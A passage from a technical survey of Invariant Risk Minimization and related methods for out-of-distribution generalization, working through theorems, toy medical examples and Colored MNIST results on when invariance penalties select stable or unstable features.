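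IRMv1 is a weaker test than IRM because it considers only one way of changing the classifier. In the earlier example, where prevalence is 10% in hospital A and 50% in hospital B, no predictor based on the sign meets IRM's condition. Yet a model that gives patients with the sign a 90% chance of disease and everyone else 10% has an IRMv1 penalty of zero in both hospitals, and would at any other prevalence. In hospital A both figures are too high, since the true ones are 50% and 1.2%. Lowering everyone's log-odds by the same amount would correct them, but IRMv1 only tests multiplying the log-odds by a constant. Shrinking the log-odds would bring the 90% closer to the truth and push the 10% further from it, and with the usual logarithmic loss the two effects cancel exactly.

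The only other rule based on the sign that has zero penalty in these two hospitals predicts a 50% chance for every patient. IRMv1 with a heavily weighted penalty would therefore select the useful model, even though that model isn't strictly invariant. This is a coincidence in a problem with no unstable features. Wang and Veitch's anticausal toy task had an unstable feature, and ordinary IRM kept using it when prevalence varied.

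### How IRM selects the cause

For a rule that predicts $aX_1+bX_2$ in the three-variable example, half the gradient in IRMv1 works out as

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2.$$

In a single environment, the expression is zero for every pair $(a,b)$ on an ellipse. The ellipse includes the environment's regression on both variables, which puts most of its weight on the symptom. The expression is zero at both values of $\sigma^2$ only if the bracket and $b^2$ are both zero, so $b=0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1.

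| Rule | Error at σ² = 10 | Error at σ² = 20 | IRMv1 penalty, both environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on pooled data: $0.06X_1+0.94X_2$ | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Predict $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Predict $X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Predict 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Of the two rules that incur no penalty, "predict $X_1$" has half the error of the other, so IRM selects it. But it has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM rule only when the penalty weight λ is above about 41.

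The table also shows that the stable rule has more than ten times the training error of ERM. It would do worse in many new environments too. If the mechanism behind the symptom never changed, ERM would be more accurate whenever $\sigma^2$ was above 0.88. In the first environment, the variance of the noise in the symptom would have to rise from 1 to more than 11 before ERM became less accurate than the stable rule. IRM is the better choice for someone who fears such a change, or who expects an environment with very little noise. At $\sigma^2=0.1$, for example, the stable rule's error is 0.10 and ERM's is 0.88.

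Several older methods fail on this example. One is to minimise the worst error among the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that under mild conditions this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training errors, and in the example any predictor that minimises such an average gives the symptom a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95. Making the distribution of features equal across environments fails because the distribution of $X_1$ changes. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for a set of variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution everywhere, fails because the noise in $Y$ changes.

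IRM succeeds in this mixed task only because the inputs include the cause. If we remove $X_1$ and leave only the symptom, the task becomes fully anticausal. The expression above reduces to $\sigma^2(2b^2-2b)+b^2$, which is zero in both environments only if $b=0$. IRM then predicts the same severity for every patient.

### When the training environments are enough

A rule that is invariant in two hospitals might fail in a third. Arjovsky and colleagues give conditions under which this can't happen for linear models. They assume that in every environment

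$$Y^e=\gamma^\top Z_1^e+\varepsilon^e,\qquad X^e=S(Z_1^e,Z_2^e).$$

$Z_1$ stands for hidden variables whose relation to the label is stable. $Z_2$ may be correlated with $Z_1$ and with the noise $\varepsilon$ in any way, and those correlations may change. The learner observes only $X$, in which a fixed matrix $S$ mixes $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, so each observed feature can depend on both. The noise must have mean zero and be independent of $Z_1$, and some linear map must recover $Z_1$ from $X$.

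The environments must also be diverse enough. Let $d$ be the number of input variables and $r$ the rank of Φ, which is roughly the number of separate features that it keeps. Environments lie in "linear general position" of degree $r$ if there are more than

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

of them and if, for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]x-\mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e]$ span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Theorem 9 in the paper then says that a representation of rank $r$ gives an invariant predictor in all the training environments if and only if it gives one in every environment of this form.

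The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a predictor passes the test in every training environment but differs from the right one. Then for each environment there is a vector, of the kind just described, that Φ maps to zero. These vectors span more than $d-r$ dimensions, but a representation of rank $r$ can map only $d-r$ dimensions to zero.

With 100 input variables, the theorem requires 200 environments if Φ has rank 1, 101 if it has rank 10 and 53 if it has rank 50. Few medical datasets come from that many hospitals. Having this many environments is sufficient but not necessary, and Arjovsky and colleagues call the requirement pessimistic. In the three-variable example, the theorem requires four environments, but two were enough.

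They also prove that almost every set of environments with enough members is in general position; exceptions require an exact coincidence. But with limited data, environments that nearly coincide can be almost as uninformative as these exceptions. Splitting one dataset at random does not create diverse environments, and splitting it by an arbitrary variable can destroy the stable relation.

Theorem 9 does not require $Z_1$ to cause $Y$, so it can cover a fully anticausal task. Suppose severity is normally distributed with variance 1 in every hospital, and a blood marker equals severity plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The best prediction of severity is half the marker, and its error is independent of the marker, as the theorem requires. But if severity had variance 4 in another hospital, the best multiplier there would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. The theorem therefore applies only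 if the label's distribution is stable. It doesn't apply to a noisy yes-or-no diagnosis, because the error in a linear prediction of a binary label depends on the features.

The linear result has no counterpart for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to define a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it usually holds, but report that they could not.

### Optimality without linear models

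Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, drop the assumption of linearity and ask when the solution of the original IRM problem also has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk. They split the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and admit every environment in which $P(Y\mid X_1)$ takes the same fixed form. Φ and $w$ can be any continuous functions. They prove that IRM is optimal for squared error if four conditions hold:

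- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover every possible value of $X_1$.
- The feature space has more dimensions than $X_1$.
- The density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous.

For classification, the last condition changes: $X_1$ must never determine the label with certainty.

The proof first shows that the best prediction from $X_1$ alone has the lowest out-of-distribution risk, because for any other rule there is an environment in which $X_2$ is pure noise and the rule does no better. It then shows that a representation that is invariant everywhere cannot depend on $X_2$. If it did, $X_2$ could take one value for sick patients and another for healthy ones in one environment, with the values swapped in a second. The same value of the representation would then mean certain disease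 in one environment and certain health in the other, so the representation would not be invariant.

The result depends mostly on the first condition, which assumes that a handful of training environments already rule out every representation that any conceivable environment would rule out. This is close to assuming that IRM works. Sufficient conditions for this assumption are known for linear models, including the general position condition above, but Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has found any for their more general setting. They also assume that the IRM problem has been solved exactly, and they do not analyse IRMv1.

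Their set of environments describes covariate shift in the stable features, which is natural when $X_1$ causes the label. But when $X_1$ is an effect of the label, a change in prevalence alters $P(Y\mid X_1)$, so hospitals A and B can't both belong to the set.

### How much data IRM needs

The results above assume unlimited data from each environment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many samples IRM and ERM need. It studies a version of IRM that minimises the training error among predictors whose average IRMv1 penalty is at most ε.

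Under covariate shift, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ is the same everywhere and both methods converge to it. Let $L$ bound the loss and $L'$ bound its gradient, and suppose that the model is one of $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates, which include the right one. To get within ν of the lowest possible error with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have more than

$$\text{ERM: }\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}\qquad\text{IRM: }\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

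samples. When there are many candidates, the first term for IRM is the larger one, and it barely differs from ERM's. With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, IRM needs about 4% more data. These are upper bounds on what each method needs, so they don't show which is better in a given case, but they give no reason to prefer IRM under covariate shift.

The picture changes when some features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. ERM stays biased however much data it gets, just as the pooled regression above keeps a weight of 0.94 on the symptom. For IRM, Ahuja and colleagues prove that more than

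$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

samples bring the coefficients within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right ones, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because the distance is a square root, halving it takes 16 times as much data. Their experiments on variants of Colored MNIST broadly agree with both predictions.

The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The data follow the linear model of Theorem 9, with bounded variables and noise of the same variance in every environment.
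- The candidate predictors include the right one and exclude any with coefficients close to zero. This removes the rule "predict 0", which never incurs a penalty.
- The environments satisfy a quantitative form of linear general position. Their number must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, $n$.

The result extends to models in which the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the stable variables, but the number of environments must then grow like $n^p$. For ten inputs ($n = 10$) and a quadratic model ($p = 2$), that is on the order of a hundred environments.

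Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai pointed out an error in the proof of the linear result in the first version of the paper. Ahuja and colleagues corrected the proof and report that the main findings are unchanged. The corrected theorem still doesn't show that the distance shrinks to zero as data accumulate from a fixed set of environments. The diversity assumption has to hold at the chosen ε, and it becomes harder to meet as ε falls. Close to the right predictor, the vectors in the general-position condition reduce to $-\mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e]$, and these can't span every direction because the noise is independent of the stable variables. For any fixed set of environments, the assumption therefore fails below some ε, where the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate is unproven.

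Like Theorem 9, this result is mostly about mixed tasks. "Anti-causal" in the paper refers to the unstable feature, and in the main examples the stable feature is a cause of the label. The result supports using IRM when a model could rely on effects of the label but also has access to its causes.

In Ahuja and colleagues' continuation of the dialogue between Eric and Irma, Irma adds that IRM can help only if the features from different environments overlap. If a network represents photographs of birds and sketches of birds in entirely separate regions, no feature value occurs in both, and we learn nothing by comparing classifiers across the two sources. This is a conjecture in the paper, but it is plausible because the definition of an invariant predictor only constrains feature values that occur in more than one environment.

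### Equal errors instead of equal classifiers

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simpler penalty. A model that relies on an unstable feature will usually have different errors in different environments, so they penalise the variance of those errors:

$$\beta\,\operatorname{Var}\big(R^1,\dots,R^m\big)+\sum_{e=1}^{m}R^e.$$

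With β at zero this is ERM. A large β forces the errors to be equal, even if the model gets worse where it was doing well. The name comes from a related version that minimises the worst error over weighted combinations of the training environments. Some weights can be negative, so the combinations can represent larger shifts in the same direction as those seen in training.

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal errors across environments can identify the causes of the label. In a linear model with squared error, three environments for each input variable are enough if each fixes that variable at a different value. A non-causal rule could have equal errors in every environment only if three different values solved the same quadratic equation, which is impossible because a quadratic has at most two solutions. The theorem assumes that the inputs include all the causes of the label, that environments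 differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the label is equally noisy everywhere.

The last assumption is essential. In the three-variable example the noise changes, and "predict $X_1$" has errors of 10 and 20. The only linear rule with equal errors in the two environments is "predict $X_2$", which has an error of 1 in both. Risk extrapolation with a large β would select this rule, which uses the symptom and discards the cause. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and found that the method performed poorly on simulated tasks of this kind. Risk extrapolation has an advantage over IRM under covariate shift. When $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed, any function of the whole input that predicts well already satisfies IRM, so the IRM penalty does not help a model that fits rare inputs poorly. A penalty on unequal errors can make the model use more of its capacity on those inputs.

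Their theorems don't cover fully anticausal tasks, but judging by the two hospitals, equal errors on sick and healthy patients may be a more suitable goal for such tasks than IRM's. If only prevalence changes, a model's overall error is a weighted average of its errors on these two groups, so it is the same at every prevalence exactly when the two errors are equal. The model that predicts 90% with the sign and 10% without it has this property, with a mean squared error of 0.09 in both hospitals. That is lower than the worse of the two hospital errors for the model trained only in hospital A, which was 0.174, but it comes with overestimating the risk of every patient in A.

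### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities are correct on average, so that 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of disease do have it. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose calibration in every training environment as a test of invariance. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on something unstable. In symbols, they require

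$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha,\ e]=\alpha$$

for every training environment $e$ and every probability α that the classifier $f$ gives there. They show that a classifier calibrated in every environment is invariant, if one treats its output as the representation. Conversely, a single adjustment to the output can make any invariant classifier calibrated everywhere without raising its squared error in any environment.

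Calibration is a stricter test than IRMv1 because it requires that no relabelling of the outputs would improve them, whereas IRMv1 only rules out gains from multiplying them by a constant. The 90%/10% model passes IRMv1 in hospital A but isn't calibrated there. Wald and colleagues also describe a simple problem with two binary features in which IRMv1 leads to a predictor that uses the unstable feature, while a calibration penalty leads to the correct predictor.

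Their first theorem concerns a fully anticausal task, which makes it the most direct theoretical support for Irma's hope about X-rays and biopsies. The label is 1 with probability η, and all the features are its effects:

$$X_{\text{stable}}\mid Y=y\ \sim\ \mathcal{N}\big((y-\tfrac12)\,\mu,\ \Sigma\big),\qquad X_{\text{unstable}}\mid Y=y\ \sim\ \mathcal{N}\big((y-\tfrac12)\,\mu_e,\ \Sigma_e\big).$$

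The mean and covariance of the unstable features depend on the environment, and those of the stable features don't. Wald and colleagues consider classifiers that apply a fixed function, such as the logistic function, to a weighted sum of the features. If there are more than $2d$ training environments in general position, where $d$ is the number of unstable features, then any such classifier that is calibrated in all of them gives the unstable features a weight of exactly zero. It therefore remains calibrated in every new environment of this kind. With ten unstable features, this takes 21 environments. (Rosenfeld and colleagues had studied a very similar model and found that IRM needs more environments than there are unstable features.)

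A classifier that always outputs η is calibrated but not useful, so a classifier must also have low error. Requiring both is enough in this model, because the log-odds of the label given the stable features are a weighted sum of those features, so the best possible classifier on the stable features is among the candidates. A classifier that is optimal for its features in every environment is also calibrated in every environment, so the theorem applies to exact solutions of the original IRM problem that have this form, though it doesn't extend to IRMv1.

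Their second theorem covers linear regression on a mix of $d_c$ causes of the label and $d$ unstable effects. With more than $\max\{d_c+2,\ d\}$ suitably varied environments, a calibrated predictor must use the causes with their true coefficients and ignore the effects.

Both theorems assume linear models and unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues describe them as motivation for their method more than a full justification of it. For a fully anticausal task, the most restrictive assumption is that the prevalence, η, is the same in every environment, although the unstable effects may change freely. This assumption is why the first theorem can guarantee a useful predictor where Arjovsky and colleagues' definitions leave only a constant. Prevalence differs between hospitals A and B, so no classifier based on the sign is calibrated in both.

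## Theory: how many environments are needed, and where the method fails

Even when a disease is equally common in every hospital, IRM can choose a predictor that fails in a new hospital, because an unstable feature may happen to meet IRM's condition in all the training hospitals. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments are needed to rule this out.

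### A label that generates every feature

Their model closely resembles the one in Wald and colleagues' first theorem. A label $y$, which is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise, generates two groups of features:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ features in $z_c$ are stable and the $d_e$ features in $z_e$ are unstable. Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ differ between environments, so the label frequency is the same in all of them. The learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. It observes $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, where $f$ is a fixed function that could in principle be inverted to recover both groups of features.

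If a predictor uses only the stable features, the best log-odds it can give are

$$\frac{2\mu_c^\top z_c}{\sigma_c^2}+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues call this rule the optimal invariant predictor.

As written, the model describes a fully anticausal task, since every feature is an effect of the label. But the paper notes that the stable features can equally well be read as causes of the label. The formula above is a logistic regression, so the same data would result if $z_c$ were drawn first and the label then assigned with these odds. Data from the model's environments can't distinguish the two readings, because they would differ only if prevalence or the distribution of the stable features changed, and the model rules out both. The theorems therefore apply to a fully anticausal task only while prevalence is stable.

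### A combination of unstable features can pass the test

When $f$ and the representation are linear, IRM finds the optimal invariant predictor if there are more environments than unstable features ($E>d_e$), barring exact coincidences. This is because every useful representation that meets IRM's condition then excludes the unstable features. If $E\le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation uses unstable features, meets the condition, and gives a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor. IRM minimizes training error among the predictors that meet its condition, so in this case it must rely on unstable features.

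With 10 stable and 90 unstable features, Theorem 9 of the original IRM paper requires 101 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues require only 91, and they also prove that 90 are too few. The original paper gave no such lower limit.

The proof constructs the misleading feature. It looks for a direction $p$, a vector of length 1, such that

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{in every training environment,}$$

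where $\tilde\mu$ is a single number. This is one equation per environment, with $d_e$ unknowns, so it has a solution when there are no more environments than unstable features. The combined feature $p^\top z_e$ then has mean $y\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. For a Gaussian feature like this, the best coefficient in the log-odds is twice the mean for $y=1$ divided by the variance. That is $2\tilde\mu$ in every training environment, even though the feature's distribution varies.

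For example, suppose two clinics photograph patients' eyes, and half the patients in each are ill. Vessel damage is the stable feature, with a mean of ½ in ill patients and −½ in healthy ones. In the first clinic, brightness has a mean of 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, and contrast is unrelated to the disease. In the second clinic, contrast has those means and brightness is unrelated to the disease. All three features have independent noise with variance 1. The sum of brightness and contrast has the same relation to the disease in both clinics. In a third clinic, staff brighten the photographs of healthy patients, so brightness has a mean of −1 in ill patients and 1 in healthy ones.

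| Features used | Accuracy in both training clinics | Accuracy in the third clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel damage | 69% | 69% |
| Brightness plus contrast | 76% | 24% |
| Vessel damage, and brightness plus contrast | 81% | 39% |

The last rule is what linear ERM would learn from the two clinics. It meets IRM's condition, so IRM learns the same rule and gives no protection. The second row illustrates another theorem, which says that a predictor using only unstable features can meet the condition and beat the optimal invariant predictor in training if the combined unstable signal is strong enough. In toy calculations, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this remained possible until the number of environments was around $d_e-d_c$.

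If the third clinic joins the training set, no combination of brightness and contrast passes any more. But a third clinic whose lighting habits were halfway between those of the first two would not rule out any combinations. How the environments differ therefore matters as well as how many there are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that an unstable feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors.

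Few real problems offer more environments than unstable features. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) gives the noise in the unstable features a different, partly random pattern of correlations in each environment, and proves that IRM can still fail with $d_e$ environments or fewer. This limit comes from IRM's objective, since the data can contain enough information to do better. In the original model, the algorithm in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) needs only two environments because it also compares the covariances of the features within each class.

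### Invariant on the training data, ERM elsewhere

The argument for linear predictors is based on counting constraints, since each environment removes one way for a predictor to use unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this counting fails for nonlinear representations, which can behave differently in different regions of the input.

The construction draws two balls for each training environment, one around the typical unstable features of each class. The representation outputs only the stable features when an input falls inside a ball, and all the features otherwise. The final classifier is the one ERM would choose using all the features. The resulting predictor matches the optimal invariant predictor inside the balls and ERM everywhere else.

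Hardly any training data fall outside the balls when there are many unstable features. If each has variance 1, the fraction outside is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\{\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\}\right),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 unstable features and $\epsilon=2$, this is about 4 examples in a million. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant.

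In a distant test environment, nearly all examples fall outside the balls. With five training environments, if the test environment's mean is at least 44 units from the centre of every ball, the predictor agrees with ERM on all but about 0.02% of the test data. (A typical training example lies about 10 units from its own centre.) If the unstable features also have a strong enough association with the label in the opposite direction, the error can exceed 97%. Reversing one training environment would not be enough to cause this error, because its examples would land in the balls already drawn for the opposite class.

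The theorem proves that such predictors exist, but not that training finds them. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that such a predictor will often do better on the penalised objective, because it has ERM's lower error on the few examples outside the balls. But a dataset of ordinary size would contain no such examples, so a network's behaviour outside the balls would depend on how it extrapolates, which the theorem doesn't address. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The theorem does show that a small penalty on the training data is no evidence of invariance far from that data. Toyota and Fukumizu's optimality theorem excludes this kind of failure by assumption.

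Rosenfeld and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that IRM would have no advantage even if the training environments covered the space of unstable features, because ERM could then be expected to do just as well. That seems too pessimistic, since when the unstable feature is a single bit, two environments already cover both of its values, and IRM can still succeed where ERM fails.

### Two noisy copies of the label

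Kamath and colleagues study that case. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has two bits. $X_1$ is a copy of the label flipped with probability α, and $X_2$ is a copy flipped with probability β. Only β varies between environments. This is a simplified Colored MNIST, with $X_1$ as the digit's shape and $X_2$ as its colour. The task is fully anticausal and has stable prevalence.

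The original benchmark has α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in the training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. ERM relies on colour and is wrong on 90% of test examples, with a test loss (half the mean squared error) of 0.985. IRM predicts $0.5X_1$ and has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. IRMv1 with a large penalty weight finds the same rule.

Kamath and colleagues then changed the flip rates to α = 0.1, with β = 0.2 and 0.25 in training, and kept β = 0.9 in the test. IRMv1 fails on this version, although it looks easier because the shape is now the stronger signal.

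The algebra shows why. Let $a$ be the prediction when both bits are 1, and $b$ the prediction when $X_1=1$ and $X_2=-1$. By symmetry, the predictions for the two opposite inputs are $-a$ and $-b$. The gradient that IRMv1 penalises is zero when

$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b.$$

Both sides are linear in β, so a rule that satisfies the equation at two values of β satisfies it at all of them. Two solutions, $a=b=0$ and $a=b=0.8$, are the ones that IRM allows. Two more have $a+b=1.25$, with one number equal to 0.956 and the other to 0.294. These last two rules use the colour, but adding environments can't eliminate them.

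| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but their predictor gives 0.30.)

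IRMv1 selects the third row because it has the lowest training loss of the zero-penalty rules. It relies on colour more than ERM does, and this reliance grows as the penalty weight increases. Like the 90%/10% model in hospital A, the rule has zero penalty because rescaling its predictions would help on some inputs and hurt equally on others. In both training environments, its predictions are too confident when the bits agree and too cautious when they disagree.

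The extra solutions exist only when α is below about 0.146. Colored MNIST has none because its α is 0.25, so IRMv1's success on it depended partly on how much label noise the dataset happened to have. The damage is to the three trained rules' probabilities. All three still follow the shape when forced to give a yes-or-no answer, and all are 90% accurate in the test.

The failure also appeared in neural networks, but less sharply. On digit images, IRMv1 clearly outperformed ERM with the original flip rates, but the two had about the same test loss with the new ones. The failure was clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately.

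Full IRM can also choose a less robust predictor, because several invariant predictors may exist and IRM ranks them by training error. Kamath and colleagues built a problem with two invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a loss that ranges from 0.455 to 0.50. If the second predictor's loss is near 0.455 in all the training environments, IRM picks it despite its higher worst-case loss.

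Limited data also cause difficulty, because sampling noise leaves no feature exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues changed the flip rates in three training environments by at most 0.005, as sampling noise could, and found that the only predictor exactly satisfying the IRMv1 condition was one that always predicts 0. A moderate penalty can tolerate such noise, but nobody has a principled way to choose its weight.

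They also prove a more hopeful result for inputs and labels that take finitely many values, with probabilities that are analytic functions (a strict form of smoothness) of some underlying parameters. In this setting, almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant in the full IRM sense. For the weaker IRMv1 condition, their proof needs infinitely many environments.

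### Features that identify the environment

Irma conjectured that IRM can help only if the features from different environments overlap. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network can avoid this overlap, and therefore the IRM constraint, by learning features that reveal which environment an input came from. It can then predict whichever label is more common in that environment. This gives a low training error when the unstable features, the environment and the label are all strongly associated with one another. Guo and colleagues call this "strong triangle spuriousness" when these associations are stronger than the one between the stable features and the label.

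One version of Colored MNIST was built to have this property. Class 1 makes up 90% of the digits in the first training environment, 10% in the second, and 50% in the test environment. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. In both training environments, a fraction ρ of class-0 digits are red. The same fraction of class-1 digits are green in the first environment and blue in the second. In the test environment, 80% of class-1 digits are red.

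At ρ = 0.8, ERM reached 30% accuracy in the test environment, IRM reached 58%, and a network trained on grey images reached 73%. To fix this, Guo and colleagues add class-conditional matching to IRM. The matching term penalises features that reveal the environment, because their distributions differ between the two environments even within one class. The better of their two versions reached 70% at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.85, it scored 64% and IRM scored 51%, but at ρ = 0.9 both scored 49%.

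Their explanation describes P(label given shape) as the same in every environment, which is impossible here. If the label agreed with the shape 75% of the time for every shape, class 1 could make up at most 75% of an environment, but it makes up 90% of the first. Shape therefore fails IRM's condition because class prevalence differs between environments. Balancing the classes would remove that obstacle, but IRM did no better when they tried it, which also complicates their explanation.

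The colour frequencies may explain this. A model could register only whether a digit is red. In both training environments at ρ = 0.8, 90% of class-1 digits and 20% of class-0 digits are not red. This feature therefore satisfies class-conditional matching exactly, and once the classes are balanced it also satisfies IRM's condition. It is 85% accurate on balanced training data, which is more accurate than shape, but only 20% accurate in the test. Like the sum of brightness and contrast, it is a combination of unstable features whose instability can't be detected from two environments. The repair excludes features that identify the environment, but it can't be relied on to exclude this one. That would fit the poor results of matching without IRM, which scored between 23% and 30% in every test.

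### When the stable features determine the label

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRM's constraint cannot exclude unstable features when Φ also contains features that completely determine the label. P(Y | Φ) then stays fixed whatever else Φ contains. This case looked easy for IRM earlier because P(Y | Φ) is the same at any prevalence.

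Their simplest example has a stable bit that equals the label and an unstable bit that matches the label with a probability that varies by environment but is always above one half. A linear classifier that gives the stable bit a weight of 1 and the unstable bit a weight of 0.9 makes no training errors, so it meets IRM's condition for classification error in every such environment, even if there are infinitely many. But if the unstable feature is a colour intensity that rises from 1 to 1.2 in a new environment, the classifier labels some 0s as 1s.

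Ahuja and colleagues prove several results for linear classification when the stable features capture all the information about the label in the input:

- If the stable features can take new values in a new environment, and the true boundary left a gap between the classes in training, no algorithm can guarantee success. Several boundaries fit the training data equally well.
- If neither the stable nor the unstable features take new values, ERM and IRM both succeed.
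- If only the unstable features take new values, ERM and IRM both fail.

They repair the last of these cases with an information bottleneck, which selects, from the predictors that are accurate enough, the one whose representation contains the least information. In the two-bit example, the stable bit alone carries one bit of information. If the unstable bit agrees with it 90% of the time, the two together carry about 1.47 bits, so the bottleneck discards the unstable one.

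A bottleneck can also select an unstable feature. Suppose the label depends, with some noise, on whether two stable bits differ, and a single unstable bit matches the label more often in training. The bottleneck alone would select the unstable bit because it is simpler. An invariance constraint excludes that bit if its accuracy varies between environments. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with an invariance constraint by adding the variance of the model's output, a practical proxy for information, to the IRMv1 objective.

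| Test accuracy | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, digit captures all label information | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Colored MNIST, colour adds information | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| A test built from COCO photographs | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

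The first two rows fit the theory well. The combined method is less dependable than the paper suggests in recommending it for cases where the kind of task is unknown. In one simulated test of the first kind, it made no errors with three training environments, but with six its error rate was 43%, compared with 2% for the bottleneck without IRM.

They place most datasets labelled by people in the first kind, which fits Eric's view of annotation. Noisy anticausal tasks usually belong to the second kind, as does Rosenfeld and colleagues' model. For example, when the stable effects of a disease leave some doubt, an unstable effect can add information. The bottleneck is therefore more relevant to annotation than to predicting a biopsy result.

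### A few labelled examples from the new environment

These repairs use only the training environments, which may not single out one predictor even in a favourable mixed task. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) finds that a set of features is invariant if it contains all of the label's direct causes and none of its effects. The direct causes are only the smallest such set, and identifying even that set requires the environments to meet two separate conditions. In a fully anticausal task, the smallest set is empty because none of the features cause the label.

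One can choose among the candidates by labelling some data from the new environment. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, from June 2026, analyses how many labels this takes in linear regression. In its main example, $Y$ is the sum of two causes and noise, and two symptoms each equal $Y$ plus noise. Each noise term has variance 1. In the new environment, both causes and the first symptom shift upwards by $t$, while the second symptom's mechanism stays the same.

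| Features used | Mean squared error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The causes and the second symptom | 1/2 |
| All four features | 1/3 + $t^2/9$ |

The rule that uses all the variables is the best of the three when $t$ is below about 1.2, but it does very badly when $t$ is large. The strictly causal rule is never the best. If the training environments differ only in the first cause, they contain no evidence that the first symptom might shift, and IRM and risk extrapolation return the same predictor as ERM.

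The number of labels needed to choose among the candidates depends on the gap Δ between the errors of the best candidate and the others in the new environment. With plentiful training data and one very good candidate, roughly $\log(\text{number of candidates})/\Delta$ labelled examples are enough, provided there are also more than a minimum number that grows slightly faster than the number of features. A matching lower bound holds for two candidates, where no algorithm with fewer than about $1/\Delta$ examples can reliably avoid an extra error of order Δ. Knowledge of the causal structure therefore helps most when the shift is large, because the unstable candidates then have such large errors that a few examples can rule them out. In simulations of the example above, eight labelled examples gave much smaller errors than four at moderate shifts.

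The procedure behind the upper bound first fits a model to half of the new data and discards candidates that are clearly worse than this model. It then averages the remaining candidates, discards any that are far from the average, and repeats. If no candidate survives the first step, it returns the model fitted to the new data, so bad causal assumptions do little harm.

The bounds hold for any list of linear predictors, whatever the causal direction, so they also cover a fully anticausal task in which the candidate predictors use different sets of symptoms. Causal knowledge only shortens the list, and sometimes little is available. In an experiment on gene-expression data with many unrecorded influences, no set of genes passed a test of invariance across the training environments, so the procedure had to choose among all 512 possible sets.

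## Theory: matching features within each class

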